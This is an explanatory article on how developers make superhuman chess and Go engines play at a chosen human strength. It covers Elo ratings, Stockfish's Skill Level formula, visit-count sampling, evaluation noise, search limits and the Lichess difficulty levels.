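# Making a superhuman game-playing program play at a chosen human level: random handicaps and learned models of human play

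## What it means for a program to play at a human level

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person. Programs that choose moves in board games are usually called engines, and most aim only to win. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitive superhuman play to 2005. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, when experts thought such a result was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Engines have kept improving since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that was already among the strongest in the world.

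Most people who want an opponent find this strength a nuisance. By the late 1990s few players had any chance against the top engines, and developers began to add settings that reduced playing strength. The free chess site Lichess, for example, offers eight weakened versions of one engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg explain that as engines grew stronger, playing against them became less fun and less instructive.

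People want a weaker program for several purposes, with different requirements. Someone who wants a fair game needs an opponent they beat about half the time. Someone preparing for a club match also needs an opponent that makes the mistakes club players make, because much of practice is learning to notice and punish them. An opponent that loses just as often through mistakes no club player would make is poor preparation. A teacher or tutoring program needs to know which moves a pupil of a given strength will find natural and where that pupil is likely to go wrong. Monroe and colleagues have such uses in mind for models that predict human moves, including tutoring and tracing how players change as they improve.

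### Ratings and the pools they belong to

The ordinary way to state a level of play is an Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_own) / 400))

If a player rated 1700 faces one rated 1500, the exponent is (1500 − 1700) / 400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is E = 1 / 1.316, or 0.76. The weaker player's is 0.24. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points, but the formula doesn't determine the mix of wins, draws and losses. Both 76 wins with 24 losses and 60 wins with 32 draws and 8 losses give 76 points. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a published table with a slightly different curve. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*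 (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) quotes the table's entry for a 75% score, which is a difference of 193 points; the formula gives 191.

The predicted result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Adding 300 points to every club member's rating would not change any prediction for games within the club. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to a reference point set within a group of players who play one another. Stockfish is a leading chess engine, and its developers make this point in their documentation and warn that ratings from groups with different reference points cannot be compared.

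Every player on Lichess starts at a rating of 1500, and the median stays close to that. Lichess says its ratings are often higher than those of FIDE or Chess.com, and it advises against comparing ratings across sites. It keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, so one person has several. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, the mean rating on Lichess in 2020 was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

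Engine rating lists use another kind of pool, in which engines play each other. Some of these lists rate Stockfish 15.1 above 4000. That rating is almost impossible to convert to the human scale because, as the Stockfish developers note, a person would first have to score at least a few wins and draws against the engine. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent scores about one point in 317 games. Even between engines, rating differences depend on the match conditions. The developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which is a convincing victory but corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Starting the games from lopsided openings reduces the number of draws and increases the measured rating gap between the same two engines.

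Saying that a program "plays at 1500" is incomplete without specifying a pool of players and a speed of play. Stockfish has a strength setting labelled in Elo points, which works partly by adding randomness to its choice of moves. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, a 2026 paper on cheating, treats 1500 on that setting as the level of a person who is past the beginner stage, and the maximum, 3190, as stronger than the world champion. However, an engine set to 1500 will not necessarily score 50% against people rated 1500 on Lichess.

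### How a program judges positions and chooses moves

Plaat describes the classical chess program as an evaluation function, which scores a position, combined with a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations. Alan Turing was already proposing this design in the early 1950s.

The traditional unit of evaluation is the centipawn, one hundredth of the value of a pawn. An evaluation of +100 for White once meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. In recent versions of Stockfish, evaluations correspond less closely to material, and the developers have rescaled them so that +100 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of the engine. When the evaluation is zero, a game between two such copies is almost certain to end in a draw.

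People do not convert advantages as reliably as engines do, and for them a different conversion makes sense. Lichess uses a curve fitted to real games, with 2300-rated players as the benchmark:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

An advantage of 100 centipawns converts to 59%, and one of 300 to 75%. The curve flattens at both ends, so the severity of a mistake depends on the evaluation before it as well as on the centipawns lost. A move that loses 300 centipawns in a level position takes the player from 50% to 25%. The same loss from +1200 to +900 lowers the percentage by about two points and rarely changes the result.

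For this reason, the studies of human play define a blunder, a serious mistake, by winning chances. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more, using win rates they tabulated from Lichess games. *Playing Dumb* (2026) has nearly the same threshold. On the Lichess curve, a 10-point drop corresponds to a loss of about 110 centipawns from a level position, but nearly 400 from a position at +900.

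Search depth is the number of half-moves (one move by one player, also called a ply) that a program looks ahead. Suppose that a queen can capture a defended pawn. A search of depth 1 stops after the capture and counts a pawn gained, while a search of depth 2 includes the recapture and counts a queen lost. The classical method, minimax, assumes the best reply at every step and picks the move with the best worst-case outcome. The number of positions to search grows quickly. White has 20 legal moves at the start and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 positions, and the Stockfish developers estimate that an exhaustive search would stall at a depth of 8 or perhaps 10. Engines search deeper by discarding unpromising lines early. At high depths Stockfish considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move, so a program that reports a given depth has not necessarily examined every line to that depth.

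Newer programs rely on neural networks with two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives each legal move a probability, for example 60% for taking back with the pawn, 30% for taking back with the knight, and 10% spread over everything else. The value estimate is the result that the network predicts from the position. In Allie, the chess program that Zhang and colleagues built, it runs from −1 (Black wins) to 1 (White wins), so +0.4 means that White is more likely to win. The meaning of the policy's probabilities depends on the training data. Leela Chess Zero's policy learns from games that the engine plays against itself, so a high probability marks a move that a deep search would favour, whereas in the same kind of network trained on games between people, it marks a move that people tend to play.

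Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, combines the policy and value outputs. Each round of the search, called a rollout, follows a line of play from the current position, preferring moves with a high policy probability or good results so far. It then takes the value estimate of the new position at the end of the line and adds it to the results of every move in that line. After a fixed number of rollouts, the program usually plays the move it tried most often. Suppose the policy gives a capture 60% and a retreat 30%. The early rollouts mostly try the capture, but the positions that follow it turn out badly. After 50 rollouts, the count might be 35 for the retreat, 12 for the capture and 3 for other moves, so the program retreats. Plaat, who was used to minimax, recalls finding it odd that a method that deliberately left moves out worked in Go, and worked much better than minimax.

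### Matching results and matching decisions

"Playing like a 1500-rated person" can mean matching results, so that the program scores 50% against people rated 1500, or matching decisions, so that it plays the move those people play in a given position. This distinction is central to much of the literature on weaker engines, and each target has its own measure.

For results the measure is skill calibration error, which Zhang and colleagues introduced. They sort a program's games against people into bands by the human player's rating. For each band they compute the program's performance rating, which is the average rating of its opponents plus the difference that the FIDE table assigns to its score, and compare this with the average rating of the opponents:

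SCE(B) = |SystemElo(B) − HumanElo(B)|

Here B is the set of games in one band. If a program scores 75% against opponents who average 1500, its performance rating is 1693 and the error is 193. If it scores 50%, the error is zero. Because the error is an absolute value, playing too well and playing too badly count equally. Zhang and colleagues test programs meant to adapt to their opponents, so the ideal score is 50% in every band. They report the mean and the largest error over bands 200 points wide.

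A program can score 50% without playing like a person. Suppose a program tosses a coin before each game, plays at full engine strength on heads and resigns on the first move on tails. It would score about 50% against players rated 1500 and also against players rated 2500. Its skill calibration error would be close to zero at every rating, although none of its games would be even. Real weakened engines are less extreme, but skill calibration error alone does not rule this one out. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg make the general point in terms of classification, where a person and a program can be right equally often and still decide very differently in the cases where they disagree.

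Move-matching accuracy, the corresponding measure for decisions, is the share of positions from real games in which the model's first choice is the move the person played. It can be computed from archived games, so the samples are large. Zhang and colleagues used 884,049 positions from Lichess. Researchers usually drop the opening moves, which a model can memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which are often close to random. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. To test whether a model fits a particular level of play, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compute the accuracy separately for players in each band of 100 rating points. A model of 1500-rated play should be most accurate for players rated near 1500.

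High move-matching accuracy does not guarantee human-level results either. Two versions of Allie matched human moves at almost the same rate, 55.7% and 55.9%, yet Zhang and colleagues measured mean calibration errors of 127 points for one and 49 for the other. This can happen because move-matching accuracy counts every move that differs from the human's as a miss, whether it is a sound alternative or gives away the queen. A single blunder may well decide a 40-move game, but it changes the accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

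No model can match human moves 100% of the time, because players of equal strength do not all play the same move. If 600 of 1,000 players rated 1500 recapture with the pawn in a certain position and 400 recapture with the knight, the best a model can do is predict the pawn capture and be right 60% of the time. The highest possible accuracy on a test set is the average, across positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move. Skidanov and Weiss (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, attribute the variation to differences in style and in how people reach decisions. The highest possible accuracy is even lower for a model that gives one answer for players of every strength, since stronger and weaker players choose different moves. This is one reason the Maia models, trained on human games, began as a separate network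 for each band of ratings.

The ceiling on prediction accuracy also depends on what information the model receives. Monroe and colleagues found that one of their smaller models rose from 54.0% to 55.4% when they added the seven preceding positions to the current one, but using 31 preceding positions brought no further gain. Some moves that look random from a single position evidently belong to a plan that began a few moves earlier. Their largest model reaches 57.1% overall, higher than the earlier methods they tested, but its accuracy for weak and intermediate players seems to level off near 50%. Larger networks improve accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones. They conclude, from where the accuracy curves flatten, that most of the remaining error at the lower levels is irreducible because the play there is simple to model but inconsistent. Measuring the ceiling directly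 would require many players of the same rating in the same position, and most chess positions outside the opening and some simple endings occur only once.

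## Weakening an engine by random choice among its moves

An engine at full strength plays the move that its search scores highest. One kind of handicap keeps the scoring unchanged but makes the engine sometimes play a lower-scored move. In *skill levels*, a thread on the chess programmers' forum TalkChess, the developer brtzsnr wanted difficulty settings for Zurichess, an engine of about 2500 Elo. Searching unpromising moves less deeply lowered its rating by at most 200 points, and removing a feature that searches checks more deeply made it stronger. So the developer turned to having the engine score several moves and play one of the weaker ones.

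### Stockfish's Skill Level

Stockfish has a setting named Skill Level that runs from 0 to 20, where 20 means full strength. At any lower level the engine chooses its move by a rule that the source code credits to Heinz van Saanen. An ordinary search gives an exact score only to the best move and merely establishes that the others are no better. To have something to choose from, the weakened engine scores at least four moves properly, and users can raise that number. Stockfish then adds a bonus, which the code calls push, to the score of each candidate:

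push = (weakness × gap + delta × r) / 128

- Weakness is 120 − 2 × level, so it falls from 120 at level 0 to 82 at level 19.
- Gap is the distance between the best score and the score of this move.
- Delta is the distance between the best and the worst candidate, with a maximum of one pawn.
- r is a random whole number from 0 to weakness − 1, drawn afresh for each candidate.

The engine plays the candidate with the highest total. If two totals are equal, it plays the one it originally ranked lower.

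The gap term adds back part of the difference between a move's score and the best score. Because weakness is always below 128, it never adds back the whole gap, so without the random term the engine would always choose the best move. At level 0 it adds back 120/128 of the gap, or about 94%. Suppose the four candidates score +50, +30, 0 and −60 centipawns, and a pawn counts 100. The spread is 110, so delta is capped at 100, and the random term adds between 0 and 93.

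| Score | Gap | Part of the gap returned | Score before the random term | Chance of being played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 28% |
| +30 | 20 | 18.8 | 48.8 | 27% |
| 0 | 50 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 25% |
| −60 | 110 | 103.1 | 43.1 | 20% |

The four moves are now within 7 points of each other, and a random number with a range of 93 determines which one is chosen. At level 19, the gap term returns only 64% of the gap, and the random term is smaller too. With the same four scores, the moves' chances of being chosen become about 50%, 33%, 15% and 2%.

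The engine can also choose a much worse move. If a candidate is 900 centipawns below the best, the traditional value of a queen, level 0 adds about 844 centipawns back to its score, and the random term can close the remaining gap of 56. This does no harm in most positions, because there are four reasonable moves and the disastrous one is not among the candidates. The danger arises when only one move is good, for example when the opponent has just captured a queen and every move except the recapture leaves the engine 900 centipawns worse off. The other three candidates are then all blunders, and the engine plays one of them nearly one time in five. If it values a queen at twelve pawns instead of nine, it blunders about one time in twenty.

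Forced mates are an exception, because engines score them in the tens of thousands, and 6% of the gap to a non-mating move is still more than the random term can cover. An engine at level 0 may therefore leave its queen to be taken but still play every mate in one. In quiet positions the rule weakens play only slightly at any level, because delta shrinks with the spread of the candidates' scores. If all four candidates lie within ten centipawns, the engine loses at most ten.

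According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the engine makes the choice at a search depth of 1 + level, so at depth 1 for level 0 and depth 11 for level 10. The lower levels therefore combine random choice with a shallow search, and some of their candidates look good only because the engine has not yet examined the opponent's reply. The source code shows that the search continues after the choice until time runs out, but the engine then plays the stored move and discards the deeper results. A faster computer or a longer game doesn't make the weakened engine stronger, as long as the search reaches the required depth.

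### From an Elo setting to a level

Stockfish's strength setting in Elo points is called UCI_Elo (UCI is the protocol through which engines communicate with chess interfaces). The engine converts the requested rating into a Skill Level. rshogi-core, a programming library for shogi, or Japanese chess, reproduces the conversion:

e = (UCI_Elo − 1320) / (3190 − 1320)

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.3114

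The engine raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 19 to 19. For a rating of 1500, e is 180/1870, or 0.096, and the level is about 1.5. For 2000, e is 0.364 and the level is about 4.2.

The push formula determines the largest error each setting allows. A move can be chosen only if the random term covers the part of the gap that the engine did not add back. The largest gap a chosen move can have is therefore (weakness − 1) / (128 − weakness) pawns, with a small correction when the level is not a whole number.

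| UCI_Elo | Level | Depth at which the engine chooses | Part of the gap returned | Largest possible error, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1320 | 0 | 1 | 94% | 14.9 |
| 1500 | 1.5 | 2 | 91% | 10.6 |
| 2000 | 4.2 | 5 | 87% | 6.7 |
| 2500 | 6.8 | 7 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3000 | 13.8 | 14 | 72% | 2.6 |
| 3190 | 18.4 | 19 | 65% | 1.8 |

The engine estimates these errors at the depth in the table, so a move may actually lose more. The figures are upper limits, and errors near them are rare. But even at 2000, the rule allows the engine to give away a rook, traditionally worth five pawns, when its own depth-5 search shows the loss.

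Before 2019, users could only change the level in whole steps, and the step from level 10 to level 11 was worth about 144 Elo points in fast games. The release note *Stockfish* (VandeVondele, 2019) introduced fractional levels such as 1.5, which the engine rounded at random to a whole level. At 10.25, it used level 11 a quarter of the time and level 10 otherwise. Over 10,000 games against level 10, the settings 10.25, 10.5 and 10.75 were 24, 68 and 99 Elo points stronger. Instead of rounding at random, the engine now keeps the fraction when it computes weakness and drops it when it computes depth, so level 4.2 has a weakness of 111.6 and chooses its move at depth 5. Between 4.0 and 4.9 only the random choice changes, and at 5.0 the engine also searches a half-move deeper.

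In July 2019, VandeVondele used fractional levels to build UCI_Elo. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) preserves his notes on how he calibrated the original version. He held a tournament among 17 settings, from 1375 to 2837, and two other engines, goldfish 1.13 and sungorus 1.4. Each side had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. He fixed goldfish at 2000, roughly its rating on the engine list CCRL, and computed the other ratings relative to that. All 17 settings had computed ratings within 45 points of their labels.

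VandeVondele presented this as mostly a test of internal consistency and called the link to the CCRL list a bit weak. In his 2019 tournament, sungorus finished about 200 points above goldfish, whereas the two are 300 points apart on the CCRL list. No people played in the tournament, so a label of 1500 meant only that the engine was about 500 points weaker than goldfish 1.13 in fast games between engines. Stockfish has since switched to the curve described above, which ranges from 1320 to 3190.

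### Choosing by visit counts

Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search don't need an extra round of scoring, because the search already counts how often it tried each move. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*, used these counts to weaken ELF OpenGo, an open-source Go program built on the method of AlphaGo Zero. If N_i is the number of visits to move i, the program plays that move with probability

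P(i) = N_i^z / (sum of N_j^z over all candidates j)

The exponent z is the strength setting. A very large z always selects the most visited move, which is what the program would play at full strength. At z = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and a negative z favours the moves that the search tried least. Take three moves with 100, 50 and 10 visits:

| z | 100 visits | 50 visits | 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
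| 2 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| −1 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| −2 | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Moves with very few visits cause problems. The search tries many moves once or twice to evaluate them, and most of them are bad. If the example had a fourth move with a single visit, that move would have an 88% chance of being chosen at z = −1. Wu and colleagues therefore discard every move whose visit count is below a fixed fraction of the highest count, usually one tenth. In the example the cut-off is 10 visits, so the move with 10 visits stays and the move with 1 is discarded.

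The power rule came from Sephton and colleagues, who tried it in 2015 on the game Lords of War. To exclude bad moves, they kept only a fixed number of the best ones, but Wu and colleagues point out that this also keeps terrible moves when only one move is viable. The same objection applies to Stockfish's four candidates in the case of the queen recapture. A relative threshold excludes the terrible moves without any special rule. If the recapture has 940 visits and three other moves have 20 each, the cut-off is 94 and only the recapture is left.

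Wu and colleagues measured the effect in matches of 250 games against the version with z = 0. The rating fell almost in a straight line as z went from 2 to −2, with a typical deviation of 48 points:

| Setting | Win rate against z = 0 | Rating relative to full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 97.6% | 0 |
| z = 2 | 94.4% | −153 |
| z = 1 | 91.2% | −237 |
| z = 0 | 50% | −644 |
| z = −1 | 21.6% | −868 |
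| z = −2 | 12.4% | −983 |
| Always the least visited candidate | 7.2% | −1088 |

A straight line is convenient because equal changes in z then produce roughly equal changes in strength. But the threshold has to suit the purpose. At the highest thresholds tested, fewer than two moves remained on average, and changing z made little difference. At very low thresholds, strength dropped quickly because moves with only a few exploratory visits could be chosen again.

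They also argue mathematically that no surviving move can be worse than the best by more than a fixed amount. They assume that a move's strength grows as a power of its visit count. The data from their games fit this assumption well on average, but a move with many visits can still be a mistake if the search has evaluated the position incorrectly.

The range from z = 2 to z = −2 covers about 830 points. The same paper puts a beginner at Go about 3,000 points below a top professional, and the full-strength program at 4,000 to 5,000 on AlphaGo Zero's scale. The program therefore remained near 3,000 or above on that scale even when it always played the least visited candidate. The threshold that excludes absurd moves also limits how weak the program can become.

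Within the setting's range, a program can adjust z automatically to match its opponent. Wu and colleagues lowered z after every win and raised it after every loss, at first by the equivalent of about 100 points and later by as little as 8. They tested this against five versions of the program with z fixed at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A program that stayed at z = 0 won between 6% and 88% of its games, depending on the opponent. Adjusting z narrowed this to 43–55%, and the average z came close to the opponent's value in each case.

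Guei (2023), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, applied the same rule to a single-player sliding puzzle and found that its effect depends on how long the program searches. With a threshold of one quarter and 140 simulations per move, the average score rose from about 325,000 points at z = 0 to 472,000 at z = 5. With 4,400 simulations, the average stayed between 538,000 and 555,000 for every setting in that range. A value of z that produces the desired strength at one search length may therefore have no effect at another. Predictable control over ratings also doesn't guarantee human-like play. In a later comparison, *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, the visit-count rule matched human moves least often of all the programs tested.

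### Noise in the evaluation

A developer can also add the randomness earlier, when the engine evaluates the positions its search reaches. This weakens the engine much less than one would expect, even though it seems like a natural way to model a weak player, who looks ahead but misjudges the resulting positions.

Beal and Smith replaced the evaluation function entirely with random numbers and found that a program searching over them played far better than one choosing moves at random. This happens because a search takes maxima and minima, which depend on how many numbers there are to choose from. Suppose the program looks two half-moves ahead and gives each final position a random score between 0 and 1. The opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so the value of the program's own move is the minimum over all replies. The expected minimum is 1/31, or about 0.03, with 30 replies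 and 1/4 with 3 replies. The program therefore tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few options, such as checks.

One half-move deeper, the program takes the maximum over its own next moves. The expected maximum of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 moves and 0.98 for 40, so positions in which the program has many moves tend to score higher. Since those moves come from active pieces still on the board, a search over pure noise tends to develop its pieces, keep its queen and restrict the opponent, all of which is sound chess. The effect disappears at a depth of 1, because the program then compares only one random number per move.

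Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, encountered the Beal effect when he added a skill setting. In Madsen's TalkChess thread *Score Inaccuracy*, Hyatt recalls that the lowest level used a purely random evaluation, yet several testers complained that it was still much too strong. He also had to slow the search to keep the engine from playing at 1800 or better with random evaluations.

Pawel Koziol adopted this combination in his engine Rodent and reported figures in brtzsnr's thread. With random errors of up to half a pawn either way and 1,000 positions searched per second, Rodent played at about 1600 to 1800. Cutting the speed to 100 positions per second, with the same errors, reduced it to a beginner that leaves pieces to be taken. Koziol also computes each error from the position itself instead of drawing a new random number every time, so a position gets the same wrong score whichever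 route the search takes to it.

Erik Madsen avoided the Beal effect in an early version of his engine MadChess by adding errors only to the moves available on the board. Before the search started, the program gave every legal move a random error within a chosen range, then added that same error to the move's score at every depth. Madsen found it easier to reason about how the errors affected playing strength this way, and he wanted to keep the displayed score from jumping around as the search went deeper.

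Ed Schröder's engine ProDeo has a "Club Player" option of the same type, which adds a random bonus of 0 to 2 pawns to the score of each legal move. Schröder says the engine keeps its normal style and blunders two or three times a game, like an average player. How often it errs depends on how many bad moves are available as well as how bad they are. If a position offers one good move and one that loses 1.5 pawns, the engine plays the bad move about 3% of the time. With twenty such bad moves, it plays one of them about 20% of the time, because each has its own chance of a large bonus. Stockfish limits this problem by choosing among only four candidate moves, as long as the user doesn't change that number.

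### Hand-written blunder rules

Hyatt objected that the Club Player option makes an engine play several moves like a grandmaster and then one like a complete beginner. Uri Blass, a player rated near 2000, partly disagreed. He wrote that most of his own moves were at grandmaster level and the rest kept him from a rating of 2600, but that a computer could seldom detect his mistakes by looking only one half-move ahead. Both were describing a distinction that a random term cannot represent, between mistakes that are plausible for a given player and mistakes that are not. Several developers have tried to write this distinction into their engines by hand.

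Koziol's attempt for Rodent, which he posted in *Score Inaccuracy*, works by leaving moves out of the search. The engine considers every move it could play now, but further ahead it randomly overlooks some possibilities, as a person might. A list of exceptions grows with the requested rating:

- From 1000, the engine never overlooks the capture of the piece that has just moved.
- From 1200, it also sees every capture by a pawn.
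- From 1300, it sees captures over a short distance.
- From 1400, it sees every promotion to a queen.
- From 1500, it sees every way of getting out of check.
- From 1600, it overlooks nothing in the nearest half-moves, and at higher ratings this safe zone extends further.

The rule about checks mattered a great deal. Levels that could miss an escape from check tended to play unsound sacrificial attacks, as one would expect if the search misses the opponent's escape and counts a harmless check as mate.

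Koziol got the method to perform at about 2000 and 2200 on the CCRL scale, but he could not stop the strength at a given setting from also depending on the style of the evaluation function. At the weaker levels, versions with a strong bias towards attacking or defending the king clearly beat balanced ones, so a single table of settings could not work for all of them. In brtzsnr's thread, he says he replaced the rules with the combination of noise and slow search because the rules needed endless adjustments and the engine still made unrealistic moves at around 1600.

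Other developers plan the blunders more directly. Deuterium's author divides the ratings into bands and sets a blunder percentage for each. The 2450 to 2500 band gets 3% with five candidate moves, the band below gets 6% with seven, and so on. At low levels, Jon Dart's Arasan chooses an inferior move at random but gives the worst ones less weight. Another participant proposed a 5% chance per move of an error worth about 2.5 pawns, with a counter to keep the errors from coming too close together. All three methods control how often the engine errs and by how much, but they don't account for whether a person would find the position difficult.

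Ted Wong, a developer who posts as kinderchocolate, made a rough attempt to link a program's mistakes to the difficulty of the position. His program scores the best four moves and adds a fixed and a random error to each score. It also makes errors more likely when the human opponent thinks for a long time, which it treats as a sign that the position is complicated. Opponents can be slow for other reasons, but with this method the mistakes at least depend on more than a random number.

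Madsen has kept revising MadChess. *MadChess UCI_LimitStrength Algorithm* summarises an intermediate version that removed some of the engine's positional knowledge, slowed its search and selected a weaker move within a permitted error. He defined a set of fixed opponents and interpolated between the two nearest to the requested rating. Next, as *MadChess 3.2 Released* describes, he set the chance of an error and its severity separately and excluded moves he considered too silly even for a novice. Weakening knowledge and search together follows Hyatt's advice in *Score Inaccuracy* that positional and tactical skill should decline roughly in proportion. Otherwise the engine combines brilliant calculation with no positional understanding, or the reverse.

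In the thread *Engines with limited strength* (Tönnsen, 2025), Madsen gave his impression of his own program, MadChess, playing at reduced strength. He described himself as a novice rated about 1000 in rapid games on Chess.com, and found that the engine gave him a fun game at a fairly consistent level, without hanging a piece after a run of brilliant moves. Another user agreed that it resembled amateur play but found it too weak in the opening when it had no library of opening moves. A third complained that Stockfish's lower levels play very unevenly.

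Calibration remains a weak point. Madsen wrote that he did not know how accurate MadChess's Elo settings were. Rasmus Althoff's engine CT800 combines noise in the evaluation with a slower search, and Althoff admits in *UCI_Elo* that the engine's scale "isn't really calibrated to anything". He started from a score of around 2100 for the engine on a small dedicated chess computer and worked downwards. Wong instead calibrated his program against people. It played hundreds of games on the Free Internet Chess Server, with a separate account for each difficulty level, and a script adjusted the size of the errors until each account reached the rating he wanted.

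## Weakening an engine by limiting its search, training or aim

A developer can also weaken an engine without making it choose bad moves on purpose. The engine can look fewer moves ahead, use a network from an early stage of training, or try to keep the game even instead of winning it. Or it can play at full strength from a starting position that favours the opponent.

### Limits on depth, nodes and time

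A program limited to depth 3 examines its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move. It can therefore find a knight fork of its own but overlook the same fork by its opponent. Suppose the program plays White and its knight can jump to c7, checking the king on e8 and attacking the rook on a8. Black has to move the king, and the knight takes the rook on the third half-move, so the program finds the fork. Now suppose it is White's turn and Black has a knight ready to jump to c2, forking the king on e1 and the rook on a1. The program considers an unrelated move, the knight check and its own king move. Its search ends there, with material still level, one half-move before Black takes the rook.

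Most engines reduce this problem by following captures beyond the limit until the position is quiet, which would reveal the loss of the rook but not threats that involve no capture. The Stockfish developers explain that a mate in five takes depth 9, because depth counts half-moves. Depth 3 is therefore enough to find a mate in two but not a mate in three. When the program is defending, its own move uses up one of the three half-moves, so it notices when that move allows mate in one but not when it allows mate in two.

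These counts assume a plain search that examines every move. Stockfish discards many lines early, and its developers say that it therefore misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. It also searches important lines, such as checks, deeper than the stated limit. A depth limit of 3 can therefore handicap two engines differently.

The same limit also matters more in some positions than in others. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish Level Settings on LiChess* (2022), Odd Gunnar Malin guessed that a program searching two moves ahead could beat a player rated 1800 in a complicated position but would miss more than a player rated 1000 does in an endgame. People can follow a simple endgame plan many moves ahead, but a depth limit stops the program's search after the same number of moves in every position.

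Depth is a coarse setting, because each extra half-move multiplies the work. With 35 legal moves per position, a full search to depth 5 reaches about 53 million final positions, and one to depth 6 about 1.8 billion, as *Research Re* (2024) calculates. A limit on nodes, the positions that the search may examine, allows much finer steps, but equal steps in nodes don't produce equal steps in strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a program that learned from games against itself. It played at 1,658 Elo when it followed its policy with no search, and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Cutting the search by 90%, from 100,000 to 10,000, lowered its rating by only 137 points, while further cuts lower it by hundreds.

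An amateur test, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, found the same flattening over more than 110,000 games. Its scale was anchored to Fruit 2.2.1, an older engine rated 2830 on a list calibrated through games between computers and people. Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 1,000 nodes per move to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000 to beat Fruit. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) was rated above 2200 with a single node, evaluating only the current position and no continuations. Since one node is the minimum, a node limit cannot make the tested network weak enough for a club player.

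The human ratings in such tests are approximate. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) placed Stockfish at depths 1 to 5 on a human rating scale and found the conversion most uncertain at the shallowest depths, which are the ones that suit weak players. At those depths, one more half-move of search changes strength so much that a small calibration error becomes a large rating error.

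The effect of a time limit also depends on the hardware, since a faster computer examines more positions per second. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) cites hardware and search depth as reasons to treat an engine's nominal strength settings as ordered labels, not human ratings. Depth and node limits at least carry over from one machine to another. All three limits work without the opponent's rating, but the user has to choose a suitable value, and the engine keeps it however strong the opponent turns out to be.

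### The eight levels on Lichess

Lichess combines depth and time limits with Skill Level, a setting which makes Stockfish choose at random among its best few moves. It uses Fairy-Stockfish, a version of the engine that also plays chess variants and extends Skill Level down to −20. The current settings are in the code of Lichess's client program, on docs.rs. A user in the forum thread *Stockfish is weakened?* found the earlier ones in an old version of the code. The rough ratings in the table come from another thread, *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, and refer to classical games over the board. The user who posted them said the lowest three were guesses.

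| Level | Skill Level | Depth limit | Time limit (ms) | Earlier Skill Level | Earlier depth limit | Rough rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 1 | under 400 |
| 2 | −5 | 5 | 100 | 3 | 1 | 500 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 150 | 6 | 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 200 | 10 | 3 | 1100 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 300 | 14 | 5 | 1500 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 400 | 16 | 8 | 1900 |
| 7 | 16 | 13 | 500 | 18 | 13 | 2300 |
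| 8 | 20 | 22 | 1000 | 20 | 22 | 2800+ |

The weakest levels used to play badly mainly because they looked only one or two half-moves ahead. They now search up to depth 5, and more of their weakness comes from random choice. Level 8 makes no random errors and stops searching after one second or at depth 22, whichever comes first. Fabian Fichter, the developer of Fairy-Stockfish, confirmed these Level 8 settings in *What is "Stockfish Level 8" on Lichess?* (2021), but had not checked whether Lichess still corrected for speed differences between the computers that calculate its moves.

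In the TalkChess thread *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Uri Blass posted a game that level 2 lost to a beginner. On move 41 the engine had a mate in one with its rook but played a different rook move. Blass noted that time and depth limits could not explain this, since finding a mate in one takes a search of a single half-move.

The negative Skill Level is a likelier cause. Stockfish's rule raises an inferior move's score by a share of the gap between it and the best move. That share is 94% at level 0, and the same formula gives 102% at level −5. If Fairy-Stockfish applies the formula unchanged below zero, a move that misses mate scores higher than the mate, and the gap is too large for the random term to reverse the order. Levels 1 and 2 would then miss every mate in one as long as their four candidates included another move, while level 3, with a share of 95%, would play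 the mate.

Another participant in the thread pointed out that level 2 also has an opening book based on players rated 1000 to 1200, so its first moves can look human even though the rest of its play uses no human data.

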